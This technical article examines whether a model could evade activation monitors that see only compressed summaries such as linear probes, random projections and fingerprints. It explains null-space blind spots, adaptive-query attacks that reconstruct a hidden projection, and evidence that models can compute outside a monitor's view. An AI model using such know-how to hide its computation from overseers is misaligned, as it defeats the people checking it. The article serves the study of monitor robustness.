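# Can a model evade monitors that see only compressed projections of its internals?

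## What a compressed monitor sees and what it discards

A large language model is a neural network made of a stack of layers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer uses as input. The vector's length, n, is called the model's width and is several thousand in current models. Activations hold much of the information the model has computed about the text so far, so developers read them to detect things the output may not show, such as the intent behind a request or whether a provider ran the model a customer paid for.

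Most monitors of a model's internals work from a summary, because full activations take a lot of bandwidth to move and a lot of space to store. The summary may be a single score, a few dozen numbers or a short log entry. A compressed monitor is any monitor that sees only such a summary. Two different activations can have the same summary, and the monitor then can't tell them apart. Linear algebra gives firm answers to part of the question of whether harmful activity could go unnoticed this way. The rest depends on how language models behave, for which there is less evidence.

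### From thousands of numbers to a few

The shortest summary in common use is the score of a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as harmful intent, from activations. A linear probe consists of a learned vector w, the same length as the activation, and a constant b. For an activation x, the score is w·x + b, the sum of the products of matching entries plus the constant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) converts the score into a probability of harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) averages the score over all the tokens of a prompt and compares the result with a threshold.

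Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer, so a linear probe adds only n multiplications per token, whereas a second language model of similar ability, reading everything the first one reads, could double the computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes, which are more elaborate than linear ones, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as language-model monitors with comparable accuracy. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) likewise found probes about as accurate as medium-sized language-model monitors. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues run a linear probe on all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more computation. Together with other changes, this cut the computation used by their safeguards by a factor of 40.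 Probes are also fast enough to run while the model is still writing its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

A random projection keeps more numbers and involves no training. *LOCKR* (2026) uses one in a detector for diffusion language models, which write by revising a whole passage over several steps and sometimes settle on a wrong answer. The detector multiplies each activation by a matrix of random plus and minus signs and keeps 128 numbers. It generates one matrix per layer from a seed, the starting value of a random number generator, and uses the same matrices throughout. Models of different widths then produce records of equal length, and the researchers can store a long history of steps and layers without keeping the full activations. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026), which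 concerns model design and not monitoring, projects activations down to 64 numbers to reduce the computation its statistics require. Its ranking of layers stayed stable when the researchers repeated the analysis on the unprojected activations.

The third kind of summary is a fingerprint, which is stored for comparison with a later recomputation. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a provider projects the model's activations with a random matrix and sends the resulting short vector to a verifier. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text, applies the same matrix and measures the distance between the two short vectors. The provider compresses the activations because sending 4,096 or more numbers for every token would be impractical.

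At two bytes per number, the activations of one layer of width 4,096 take up 262,144 bytes for 32 tokens and more than eight gigabytes for a prompt of a million tokens. *VeriLLM* (2025) gives the size of a fingerprint in an older scheme, TOPLOC, as 258 bytes for 32 tokens, about a thousand times less than the raw activations.

### The row space and the null space

The theory of sketching studies short summaries of long vectors. Its central object is the linear sketch, which *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2018) defines as the product Ax, where x is a vector of length n and A is a matrix with n columns and far fewer rows. Each row gives one measurement of x, and the number of rows, k, is the sketch size.

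A linear probe is a sketch with k = 1 and w as its only row. Averaging over tokens does not change this, because the average score equals the score of the average activation. The projections in *LOCKR* and *DiFR* are linear sketches with larger k. TOPLOC's fingerprint is not linear because it records the largest entries of the activation, and which entries those are depends on x. A monitor can process Ax further, even with a neural network, but no processing can restore the information that multiplying by A removed.

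What the multiplication removes has an exact description. The row space of A is the set of all vectors that one can build by adding up multiples of its rows. The null space is the set of vectors that A maps to zero, which are the vectors at right angles to every row. Any x splits in exactly one way into a part r in the row space and a part z in the null space, and

Ax = Ar + Az = Ar.

Exchange z for any other vector in the null space, however large, and the sketch stays the same to the last digit.

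If n = 4,096, k = 64 and the rows are linearly independent, the row space has 64 dimensions and the null space has 4,096 − 64 = 4,032. A vector in a random direction has on average k/n of its squared length in the row space, here 1.6%, because its squared length is divided equally on average among 4,096 perpendicular directions, 64 of which lie in the row space. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) gives the full distribution of this share, a Beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (n − k)/2. Its standard deviation in this example is about 0.27 percentage points, so a random direction very rarely has even 3% of its squared length in the row space. For a one-row probe, the average share is 1/4,096, or 0.02%.

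The rule seems to describe real activations fairly well, even though they do not point in random directions. Bell took ten open models and compared the distances between activations of neighbouring prompts before and after projection onto 128 directions. The fraction of the distance that survived closely followed √(k/n), the value for random directions (the square root appears because these are lengths, not squared lengths). A probe differs in that training chooses its direction w because harmful and harmless examples differ along it, so the single number that remains helps to tell them apart.

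### What a random projection guarantees

A sketch that retains 1.6% of the squared length can still be used to estimate the total. The *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explain that a random projection retains k/n of the squared length on average, so multiplying by n/k corrects for the loss. In the example, the factor is 64. A usually includes this correction already.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, states how good the estimate is. In words: choose any vector, then draw a suitably scaled random matrix, and the squared length of the sketch will very probably be close to the squared length of the vector. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, gives a version that amounts to

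Pr[ (1 − ε)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x‖² ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, ε the tolerated relative error and δ the tolerated chance of failure. The required k grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε². The width n does not enter at all, so a wider model needs no longer a sketch.

*Sparse Random Matrices for Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) sets out the main steps for calculating the error when the matrix has Gaussian (normally distributed) entries with mean 0 and variance 1/k. Each entry of Ax is a sum of independent normal variables weighted by the entries of x, so it is also normal, with mean 0 and variance ‖x‖²/k. The squared length of the sketch Ax is the sum of the squares of its k independent entries, so it equals ‖x‖²/k times a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom, which has mean k and variance 2k. The estimate of ‖x‖² is therefore correct on average, with a relative standard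 deviation of √(2/k). At k = 64, this is about 18%. Reducing it to 5% would take 800 rows, and 1% would take 20,000, more than the 4,096 numbers in the original vector.

Because Ax − Ay = A(x − y), the guarantee for lengths also applies to distances, which is why a verifier can compare fingerprints. One matrix can work for a whole list of vectors if the chance of failure for each pair is small enough that the chances for all pairs add up to less than one half. This only requires k to grow with the logarithm of the number of vectors, so squaring the length of the list doubles k.

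Compression preserves dot products less accurately. Freksen shows that the error in x·y is at most about ε‖x‖‖y‖, which is small relative to the vectors' lengths but may be large relative to the dot product itself. For two vectors of length 1 nearly at right angles, the Gaussian estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√k, or 0.125 at k = 64. Suppose that a property shows up in activations as a component of 0.05 along some direction. A probe fitted to that direction would measure the component exactly, but an estimate from 64 random measurements would have a standard deviation 2.5 times as large as the component, so a monitor could miss the property even if the model weren't hiding it.

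### Where independence comes in

Hardt and Woodruff distinguish a "for each" guarantee, under which a random A works with high probability for any one fixed x, from a "for all" guarantee, under which a single A works with high probability for every x at once. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a "for each" guarantee. A "for all" guarantee for lengths is impossible when k is smaller than n, because every such matrix has a non-zero vector in its null space, and the sketch of that vector has length 0. "For all" guarantees are possible only if one restricts the inputs or accepts a weaker kind of accuracy.

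The calculation with Gaussian entries shows where a "for each" guarantee can break. It treats the entries of x as constants and averages over the random entries of A. If someone picks x after learning something about A, the entries of x are no longer constants, and the average no longer describes the case at hand. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, illustrate this with a sketch of one row, a vector s of random signs, +1 or −1. The estimate of ‖x‖² is (s·x)². Expanding the square gives

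(s·x)² = Σ xᵢ² + Σ sᵢsⱼxᵢxⱼ (the second sum over i ≠ j).

The first sum is the true squared length of x. In the second, each product sᵢsⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the terms average to zero for a fixed x. But if x equals s, every term in the second sum is +1, and the estimate is n² when the true squared length is n. For n = 4,096, the estimate is 4,096 times too large. Flipping the signs of half the entries of x then reduces the estimate to 0 without changing the length of x.

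Inputs can come to depend on A without anyone reading A, through adaptive queries, which are inputs chosen in light of earlier answers. In Hardt and Woodruff's setup, a responder sees only Ax and returns some answer f(Ax), and the other party may base each new x on all the answers so far. A person who rewords a refused request and tries again is making adaptive queries, and so is anyone who adjusts a model until a probe stops flagging it. Adaptive queries can also arise without malice. Woodruff and Zhou give the example of recommendation systems, where users react to what the system shows them and their reactions become its next data.

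How much the other party can learn depends on its access. With black-box access, it sees only the monitor's answers, perhaps only whether a request went through. With white-box access, it also sees the monitor's parameters and randomness, including A. Compressed monitors differ widely in the access they allow. A company can keep its probe's weights private, but in *DiFR* the provider needs the seed to compute the fingerprint, so the party being examined has the projection matrix.

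### Whether a blind spot exists, can be found and is of use

A blind spot is a set of inputs on which a monitor errs because its compressed summary of the model's internals has lost what distinguishes them. A model can evade a monitor through a blind spot only if the blind spot exists, someone or some process finds it, and the model can do useful work inside it.

The null space proves that some activations will fool a monitor that estimates length, but it doesn't prove the same for a monitor that looks for harmful intent. If every harmful activation scored high on w·x and every harmless one scored low, the monitor wouldn't need the other 4,095 dimensions. Trained probes don't separate the two nearly that well. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe with an averaged score missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. When they used the highest running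 average of the linear score instead, misses on long prompts fell to about 2%, but false positives on ordinary long prompts rose from 0.5% to 14%. The activations had contained the signal, but averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens had diluted it.

Anyone with white-box access can, in principle, find a blind spot easily. For a projection matrix with 64 rows and 4,096 columns, standard elimination finds the entire null space in about 17 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a moment. Black-box access requires queries, and Hardt and Woodruff proved that a number polynomial in the sketch size is enough to make a linear sketch that estimates vector lengths fail. But both results concern vectors, and a user submits text. To exploit a direction in the null space, the user would need a prompt that moves the model's activations along it while still conveying the request, and such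 a prompt may not exist. Training can shift activations more directly, so the obstacle is probably lower for a process that changes the weights.

The evidence on useful work is the most indirect. In a middle layer of several models, Bell identified the 128 directions to which next-token predictions were most sensitive, and deleted that part of the activation. This shifted predictions by only 0.06 nats in Mistral-7B and 0.20 in Qwen3-14B. (Nats here measure the difference between two probability distributions, with 0 meaning they are identical.) Keeping only those 128 directions shifted predictions by 5 to 10 nats. The older GPT-2 models showed the reverse pattern. So a newer model can predict ordinary text from the rest of its activation, even when the 128 deleted directions are chosen for their importance. This makes it rather plausible that a model could do useful work outside a monitor's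 view. But Bell deleted the directions at only one layer and tested on encyclopedia-style text, and nobody had trained these models to move a particular computation out of view and keep it working, as evasion would require.

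## How answers expose a hidden linear projection

Someone who never sees a projection matrix can still reconstruct it from answers computed with it. The smallest example is the one-row sketch of random signs described earlier, called the AMS sketch after Alon, Matias and Szegedy. A responder keeps the sign vector s secret and gives ⟨s,x⟩², the squared dot product, as its estimate of ‖x‖².

Let n = 4 and s = (1, −1, 1, 1), and write eⱼ for the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The querier submits e₁+e₂, e₁+e₃ and e₁+e₄. Each answer equals (s₁+sⱼ)², which is 4 if the two signs agree and 0 if they differ. The answers are 0, 4 and 4, so the second sign differs from the first and the other two match it. Only s and −s fit these answers, and no further query can help because both vectors give the same answer to every query.

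| Input | True squared length | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 4 | 16 |
| (1000, 1000, 0, 0) | 2,000,000 | 0 |

The errors for the first three inputs come from the noise of using a single random row, not from adaptivity. Averaging over many rows would bring the estimates close to 2. But the querier chose the last two inputs after reading the answers. One equals s, and the other lies in the null space.

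More rows do not help a responder that reports the length of its sketch exactly. Write q(x) = ‖Ax‖² for the answer to x. Expanding the square gives

⟨Ax, Ay⟩ = ½ [ q(x+y) − q(x) − q(y) ],

an identity that Woodruff and Zhou use against estimators of this kind. By asking about every eᵢ and every eᵢ+eⱼ, the querier obtains all the entries of the matrix AᵀA. This matrix has the same null space as A, because x·(AᵀAx) = ‖Ax‖². The responder would have to say less, or compute something other than the length of its sketch.

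### The theorem

In a theorem first published in 2013, Hardt and Woodruff showed that neither change is enough. Their task, GapNorm(B), requires only a one-bit answer: 0 if ‖x‖ ≤ 1, 1 if ‖x‖ ≥ B, and either for lengths in between. The task is very easy when B is large. At B = 1,000, the responder only has to tell short vectors from vectors a thousand times longer. Anyone who can estimate lengths to within a factor smaller than B can solve GapNorm(B), so a sketch that fails at this task can't estimate lengths that accurately either.

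The theorem covers any matrix A with k rows, where k is at most n minus a constant multiple of log(nB), and any rule f that maps Ax to 0 or 1. The same randomised procedure works against every such A and f. Using only the answers, it finds with high probability a distribution of inputs on which the responder gets GapNorm(B) wrong with constant probability, meaning a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in k and B, but the degree is high. The proof as written uses a sample size that grows faster than n¹¹.

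The condition on k is weak. The detailed version of the theorem requires B to be at least 8 and n to be at least k + 90 log(Bk). For n = 4,096 and B = 8, with natural logarithms, this allows up to about 3,180 rows, more than three quarters of the full width. The sketches of 64 or 128 numbers described earlier are far below that limit. A responder with n linearly independent rows could recover x exactly and never err, so the theorem leaves only a narrow range of k uncovered below that trivial case.

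The querier sends its queries in at most k rounds, and no query depends on the answer to another in the same round. Hardt and Woodruff point out that far fewer than k/log k rounds would not be enough. With so few rounds, a responder with random Gaussian rows could divide the rows into blocks and use a new block for each round. Each block would face only queries chosen without knowledge of it, and the querier would need more than polynomially many to make it fail.

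### Why correct answers correlate with the row space

If the responder in the proof makes mistakes on the current queries, the querier has already found inputs on which the responder fails. Otherwise, the responder's correct answers reveal a direction in the row space.

We can assume the rows of A are perpendicular and have length 1, since the responder can convert any other sketch to this form. Seeing Ax is then the same as seeing r, the part of x in the row space of A. The querier draws each entry of x independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², so ‖x‖² is close to nσ². After rescaling, the responder must answer 0 when σ² is small and 1 when it is large.

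The vector r is also Gaussian, with k coordinates and no preferred direction, so only its squared length R = ‖r‖² contains information about σ². R has mean τ = kσ² and a relative standard deviation of √(2/k). Whatever the responder computes, its behaviour on these queries is described by a function h(R), the probability that it answers 1 given R.

Suppose k = 64 and the responder answers 1 whenever R exceeds some threshold. The querier sets σ² so that the mean of R equals the threshold. About 48% of the answers are then 1, and on those queries R averages about 15% above its mean, because their inputs happened to have a larger component in the row space. The null-space component of x has the same distribution on those queries as on all queries, since it is independent of r and the responder never sees it.

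A threshold is a naive rule, though. A responder might raise h very slowly from 0 to 1, or make it go up and down, in the hope that the correlation disappears at every value of σ². The conditional expectation lemma rules this out. For a responder that is correct at both ends of the range, and for k larger than some constant, there is a τ between k and Bk at which

E[ R | answer is 1 ] ≥ τ + 1/(4B),

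and at which the answer 1 has probability at least 1/(40B²k).

Hardt and Woodruff prove this by adding up the correlation over all scales at once. Let ν_τ(R) be the probability density of R when its mean is τ, and define

D(R) = ∫ (R − τ) ν_τ(R) dτ, with τ running from k to Bk.

At each scale the deviations R − τ average to zero, so D integrates to zero over all R, and a responder that always answered 1 would show no correlation in total. But D is negative for every positive R up to Bk/2, and positive values above that point balance this. Well inside the range, D is close to −4R/k. This is because the chi-squared distribution is skewed, so when all scales are added up, a given value of R comes slightly more from distributions with a mean above R than from those with a mean below it.

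Unlike the always-1 responder, a correct responder must nearly always answer 0 at small R, which removes negative terms from the total. At intermediate R it may give either answer, but each 0 removes more negative terms. At large R it must nearly always answer 1, so the positive terms stay. The total ∫ h(R) D(R) dR is therefore positive, and Hardt and Woodruff show that it is at least k/4. Since τ runs over a range shorter than Bk, at least one scale must contribute 1/(4B) or more.

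This bound is much smaller than the threshold rule's 15%. With B = 8, it guarantees an excess of 1/32 in a quantity whose mean is at least k, so for k = 64 the guaranteed excess is under 0.05% of the mean. The lemma therefore allows for a responder that leaks very little per answer, which is one reason the proof needs so many queries. The excess cannot be zero as long as the responder answers correctly on very short and very long inputs.

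### Combining weak correlations into one direction

No single query with the answer 1 says much about the row space. The querier collects a large number of them, g₁, …, gₘ, as the rows of a matrix G and looks for the unit vector v that maximises

‖Gv‖² = ⟨g₁,v⟩² + … + ⟨gₘ,v⟩².

This v is the top right singular vector of G, which standard software computes quickly.

To see why it lands in the row space, consider the average of ⟨g,v⟩² over queries with the answer 1. If v lies in the null space, the average is σ², exactly as it would be without selecting on the answer. In the row space, k perpendicular directions share the excess of 1/(4B), so at least one of them, u, has an average of at least σ² + Δ with Δ = 1/(4Bk). For a mixture v = αu + βw, where w is a unit vector in the null space and α² + β² = 1, the average is

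α²(σ² + Δ) + β²σ² = σ² + α²Δ.

The cross term averages to zero because the null-space part of a query is independent of the answer and equally likely to point either way. Any component of v in the null space lowers the average, so the average is largest when v lies in the row space.

With finitely many queries the averages are only approximate, and they have to be accurate in every direction at once, or the procedure might choose a null-space direction by chance. Hardt and Woodruff therefore cover the unit sphere with a finite grid of about exp(n log n) vectors. With polynomially many queries, the chance of a misleading average at any one grid point falls to about exp(−n log² n), so the chance of one anywhere on the grid is still small. All but a tiny fraction of the resulting v's squared length lies in the row space, and that fraction shrinks polynomially as n grows. Woodruff and Zhou add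 an upper bound on the length of the query vectors, which the concentration inequality requires.

The querier doesn't know in advance which σ² will show the correlation, so it tries a fine grid of values between 3/4 and B. As it goes, it checks the answers at both ends of that range. If large inputs get too many 0s or small inputs get too many 1s, it stops, because it has found a distribution on which the responder errs.

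One round would reveal the whole row space if the responder used the threshold rule. Among queries with the answer 1, the average of ⟨g,v⟩² would be about 1.15σ² in all 64 directions of the row space and σ² in the remaining 4,032, so the top 64 singular vectors would all point into the row space. The general proof relies on finding only one direction per round, because a responder can use a few of its rows at first and save the others for later.

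### Repeating the argument until the responder must err

Let V be the span of the directions found so far. In the next round, the querier draws Gaussian vectors perpendicular to V. For these queries, the row space has effectively lost a dimension, and the conditional expectation lemma applies to what remains.

The vectors in V are only approximately in the row space, so a responder might be able to exploit the small error. To prevent this, the querier adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/4 to all n entries of each query. If two Gaussian distributions with this variance have centres a distance δ apart, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most 2δ, so they are hard to tell apart when δ is small. Let W be the nearest subspace to V that lies exactly in the row space. Removing V from a Gaussian vector instead of W shifts the result by at most the length of the vector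 times the distance between V and W. The noise hides this shift, so the responder behaves almost exactly as it would if V were exactly in the row space. Hardt and Woodruff show that the error stays small enough over all k rounds.

If the responder has stayed correct until the end, V nearly coincides with the row space. Queries perpendicular to V then lie almost wholly in the null space, so the responder receives only the added noise, which is the same whatever σ² is. If it answers 1 with probability p, it errs with probability p on short inputs and 1 − p on long ones, and at least one of these error probabilities is one half or more. In the example with n = 4, this corresponds to asking at random about either the zero vector or (1000, 1000, 0, 0).

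This step is also the reason for the condition on k. The querier needs inputs whose true length it can rely on. A Gaussian vector in the null space has n − k free coordinates, and the relative spread of its squared length is √(2/(n−k)). With only a few free coordinates, some inputs with a large σ² would be short by chance, and 0 would be the correct answer for them. A number of free coordinates proportional to log(nB) makes this rare enough.

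A responder that fails in an early round may fail on only a small fraction of inputs, one that shrinks as n grows. To get a constant failure rate, Hardt and Woodruff apply the theorem to an imaginary responder that receives a number of vectors proportional to log(Bn) at once and answers with the majority of the real responder's answers. If the real responder were right 90% of the time on most of the vectors, the majority would almost never be wrong. But the theorem gives inputs on which the majority is wrong more often than that, so the real responder must do badly on a substantial share of the individual distributions.

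The result also holds for other measures of a vector's size. The p-norm of a vector x is the pth root of the sum of |xᵢ|ᵖ, and for p ≥ 1 it differs from the ordinary length by a factor of at most √n. This factor doesn't affect the theorem, because B can be any polynomial in n. The result also applies to compressed sensing, which tries to recover the few largest entries of a vector from a sketch. A common guarantee in compressed sensing limits the error to C times the length of the rest of the vector. Hardt and Woodruff show that, for constant C, a linear sketch can keep this guarantee against adaptive inputs only if its number of rows is proportional to n, even when the aim is to recover a single entry.

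### Why computing power, cryptography and privacy do not help

The rule f can be any function of Ax, even one that no computer could evaluate, and the responder may know A perfectly. More computation doesn't help, because correct answers themselves leak information about A. The conditional expectation lemma depends only on how often the responder answers 1 at each R, not on how it computes the answer. In the last step, two inputs of very different length have the same sketch, so no function of the sketch can distinguish them.

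The querier needs only polynomial time, which rules out the usual cryptographic defence of making a secret infeasible to compute in polynomial time. Randomising the answers also fails. Hardt and Woodruff extend the theorem to responders that use new randomness for every answer, and even to responders that change their rule each round and know the subspace from which the queries come. Their argument requires only that the projection's row space stay the same.

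They also conclude that no responder can correctly answer polynomially many GapNorm queries from a linear sketch while protecting A with differential privacy. An algorithm that works on secret data is differentially private if changing one entry of the data barely changes the probability of any output. Here, the secret data would be the random bits that encode A. If the answers were differentially private, those bits would remain close to unpredictable for anyone who had seen the answers, and one could then argue that the sketch still works on the next input. But the querier in the theorem reconstructs the row space from correct answers alone, so those answers can't provide this protection.

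Hardt and Woodruff contrast this with counting queries, which ask how many records in a database have some property. A differentially private algorithm can answer nearly exponentially many of these, even when each query depends on earlier answers. So the obstacle is specific to estimating length from a linear sketch. It also concerns polynomially many queries, so differential privacy might still protect a sketch that answers fewer.

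### Integer inputs and finite precision

Hardt and Woodruff's querier submits vectors of real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, and for such inputs the theorem as stated is false. Suppose every entry of x is a digit from 0 to 9 and A is the single row (1, 10, 100, 1000). The sketch of (3, 1, 4, 1) is 3 + 10 + 400 + 1000 = 1413, and reading its digits backwards gives x, so one row is enough to recover the input exactly. The null space still contains nonzero vectors such as (10, −1, 0, 0), but no two distinct permitted inputs differ by a vector in it.

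The trick depends on very large entries in A. For a width of 4,096, the last entry of the row would have 4,096 digits, and the sketch would take up as much space as the input. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the entries of both A and the input to be integers no larger than a polynomial in n.

Such a sketch must lose information because there are far more possible inputs than sketches. Suppose n = 4,096 and k = 64, the inputs have integer entries from 0 to 255, and the matrix has integer entries from −255 to 255. Each of the 64 measurements is then smaller than 2²⁸ in absolute value, so there are at most 2¹⁸⁵⁶ different sketches. There are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible inputs, so on average at least 2³⁰⁹¹² inputs share each sketch.

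That proves collisions exist, but not that a querier can find them from the answers. The 2013 proof relied on Gaussian vectors having no preferred direction, which is not true of integer vectors. If the querier rounds a Gaussian vector to integers, the responder may learn something from the direction of r as well as its length, and the reduction to a function h(R) no longer holds.

Gribelyuk and colleagues repair the argument with discrete Gaussians, distributions over integer vectors in which the probability of x is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2σ²). The sketches of all integer vectors form a lattice, a regular grid of points in k dimensions. They need the sketch of a discrete Gaussian to look like a continuous Gaussian rounded to this grid, which it does if σ is large and the null space of A is spanned by short integer vectors. Not every A has such a null space, but they prove that adding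 rows, up to a total of 4k, can always produce a matrix that does. Extra rows can only give the responder more information, so a proof against the larger sketch also covers the original.

The proof then adds random noise to the sketch, spread evenly over one cell of the grid. The responder loses no information, because it can round the noise away, and the noisy sketch has almost exactly the distribution of a continuous Gaussian. The integer version of the conditional expectation lemma follows by contradiction. If a responder for integer inputs gave answers that showed no correlation with the row space, one could turn it into a responder for real inputs by rounding each real sketch to the nearest grid point before passing it on. The new responder's answers would also show almost no correlation with the row space, which would contradict Hardt and Woodruff's lemma.

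With the lemma restored, the rest of the proof works much as before. For any B and any integer sketch with k rows, where k may be nearly as large as n, a randomised procedure finds an integer vector for which the responder's length estimate is off by more than a factor of B. The procedure uses k rounds and a number of queries polynomial in k and log n.

The result weakens the objection that the 2013 theorem depends on infinitely precise numbers. Matrices of random signs, such as the one in *LOCKR*, already have integer entries, and Woodruff and Zhou note that rescaling turns any matrix with b-bit entries into one with integers of size at most 2ᵇ. Activations stored as 8-bit integers fit the setting directly. Floating-point formats fit less well because they space small numbers much more finely than large ones, so putting them on a common integer scale can produce very large integers. The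 theorem also still assumes that the querier can submit any integer vector.

Both theorems also depend on the assumption that the responder draws all the randomness in its sketch at the start. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines several linear sketches into a non-linear algorithm that starts new sketches, with new random bits, while the data is still arriving. The algorithm estimates squared length accurately on adaptive inputs with memory that grows only as a power of log n. This refuted a conjecture that any robust method would need memory proportional to n.

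## How many adaptive queries one fixed projection can withstand

Hardt and Woodruff's query count is polynomial in the sketch size k, so how many queries a fixed projection can withstand depends heavily on the exponent. For k = 64, k² is 4,096 and k¹¹ is about 7 × 10¹⁹. Work published between 2023 and 2026 brought the exponent down to 2, apart from logarithmic factors.

Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) note in *The Cost of Compression* that one random matrix can answer exponentially many queries in k with a constant relative error, if the queries are fixed in advance. When queries depend on earlier answers, the best known defences blur the answers, which keeps them correct for about k² queries. Until 2026, nobody knew whether a better matrix or a better way of answering could handle many more.

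### How small errors add up

The signal is the value of one input coordinate, h, and the other coordinates hold a random noise vector z of length 1. A random sketch partly mixes the two, so an estimate of the signal has an error Δ that depends on z. If the sketch has k random rows, Δ is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√k.

Suppose the querier has r such noise vectors and knows the sign of Δ for each. It reverses the vectors with a negative Δ and adds them all up. The sum contains a false signal of about 0.8r/√k, because a normal variable lies on average 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. Its length is only about √r, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Scaled back to length 1, the sum has a false signal of

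0.8 √(r/k),

which reaches 1 at r ≈ 1.6k, or about 100 queries for k = 64. The sketch then shows a signal as large as the whole vector, although coordinate h is zero.

The standard estimators for the Johnson–Lindenstrauss projection and the AMS sketch reveal the sign of Δ fairly directly, so the known attacks on them need only about k queries. A responder can hide the sign better, for instance by adding noise to its answers. If the correlation between its answers and the sign falls to the order of 1/√k, each query contributes a false signal of order 1/k. The false signal in the rescaled sum is then of order √r/k, which reaches 1 when r is about k². The quadratic limit therefore depends on whether a responder can reduce the correlation further and still answer correctly.

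Cohen, Nelson and colleagues (*Tricking the Hashing Trick*, 2023) proved that it can't for CountSketch, a linear sketch for finding the largest entries of a vector. CountSketch has ℓ groups of b rows, and each group assigns every coordinate to one of its rows at random, with a random sign. Each coordinate therefore affects ℓ of the ℓ·b measurements, so ℓ replaces k in the calculation above.

The responder only has to report which entries are heavy, meaning that their square exceeds a fraction ε of the vector's squared length. It may use any rule, remember earlier queries and change the rule between them, as long as it nearly always reports heavy entries and rarely reports entries that are zero. At intermediate values, it could report entry h less often as the entry grows. The querier therefore draws the value of entry h at random from an interval that runs from values hard to distinguish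 from zero up to values the responder must report. Averaged over this interval, a correct responder reports h more often when its value is larger. But the sketch contains only the sum of the signal and the noise, so the responder also reports h more often when the noise has a positive Δ. Cohen and colleagues show that this bias is large enough for an attack with O(ℓ²) queries.

The same method works on the AMS sketch and on responders that estimate dot products from a CountSketch. Estimating these dot products is close to what a monitor does when it uses a random projection to estimate how far an activation points in some direction.

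Hardt and Woodruff's querier finds long vectors that are almost invisible in the sketch. The CountSketch attack finds a vector whose sketch falsely indicates a heavy entry. Because the sketch is linear, that vector can also be used to hide a real heavy entry. Subtracting a suitable multiple of it from an input with that entry can cancel the entry's average measurement.

However, the guarantee is weaker than Hardt and Woodruff's. It ensures that one input has a misleading sketch, but not that the responder will misjudge that input. A specialised estimator might detect that the sketch differs from any ordinary one and still answer correctly.

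### Every matrix, with a single batch of queries

Ahmadian and colleagues extended the quadratic attack to length estimation from any linear sketch, provided that n is at least of order k². Their queries have the form

v = w·e_h + c·z,

where e_h is the vector with a 1 in position h, z is Gaussian noise of length about 1 on other coordinates, c is a small constant and w varies around 1. The responder says whether the length is below one threshold or above a slightly higher one.

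The querier chooses h at random because a designer could use some rows to measure particular coordinates exactly, but k rows are too few to protect most coordinates this way. The noise must cover more than k coordinates. If an input has at most k non-zero entries, all in known positions, it can be recovered exactly from a typical sketch with k rows, so a responder could give exact answers that reveal nothing about A.

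The querier draws all its queries in one batch and adds up the noise vectors, each multiplied by the answer, +1 or −1. After a number of queries of order γ²α²k² log²k, one of two things has happened. Either a constant fraction of the answers had a relative error above α, or the sum yields an input on which the best possible estimator for these queries is off by a factor of at least γ. (The theorem prints α⁻² where this formula has α², but the last step of its proof gives α².)

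In the second case, the responder that gave the answers may not be using that estimator, so it need not be wrong. A single batch can't guarantee more, because an attack that defeats every responder needs at least about k rounds, as Ahmadian and colleagues note. They argue that the weaker result still matters in practice, since training tends to produce the best estimator for the training data. That argument is fair for a monitor with fixed parameters, but less convincing for one that its developers keep retraining on new inputs.

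They also tried a simplified attack on random matrices with k between 100 and 1,000, drawing 20 new matrices for each setting. The ratio of the estimated length to the true length grew roughly with the square root of the number of queries, matching the calculation above. Using more rows slowed the growth. Adding noise to the answers also slowed it, but made the answers less accurate from the start.

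The attack worked even with n = 2k coordinates, far fewer than the k² in the theorem. The proof needs the larger number to ensure that the responder can't choose signs that make the sum very long. No choice of signs can do that if the noise has at least as many dimensions as there are queries. At a width of 4,096, the k² requirement would limit the theorem to about 64 rows even if all its constants were 1.

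The simplified attack always used w = 1, so every query had a length close to √2. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that a responder that always answered √2 would have been right every time and revealed nothing. In the full attack w varies, so this constant answer no longer works.

### A responder that knows everything except the current input

Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, proved that about k² queries are enough to make the responder fail, for any matrix and any way of answering. Their theorem allows what they call an informed responder. Before each query, the querier announces the probability distribution from which it will draw the input. The responder is also given A, the attack algorithm and the full history, and it may choose any rule for this one answer, with unlimited computation and private randomness. The querier then draws the input, the responder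 sees the input's sketch and answers, and the querier reveals the input. When it answers, the responder lacks only the information that the sketch has lost. Any real monitor that works from a fixed linear sketch has less information than this, so the theorem also covers it if its task is to estimate length.

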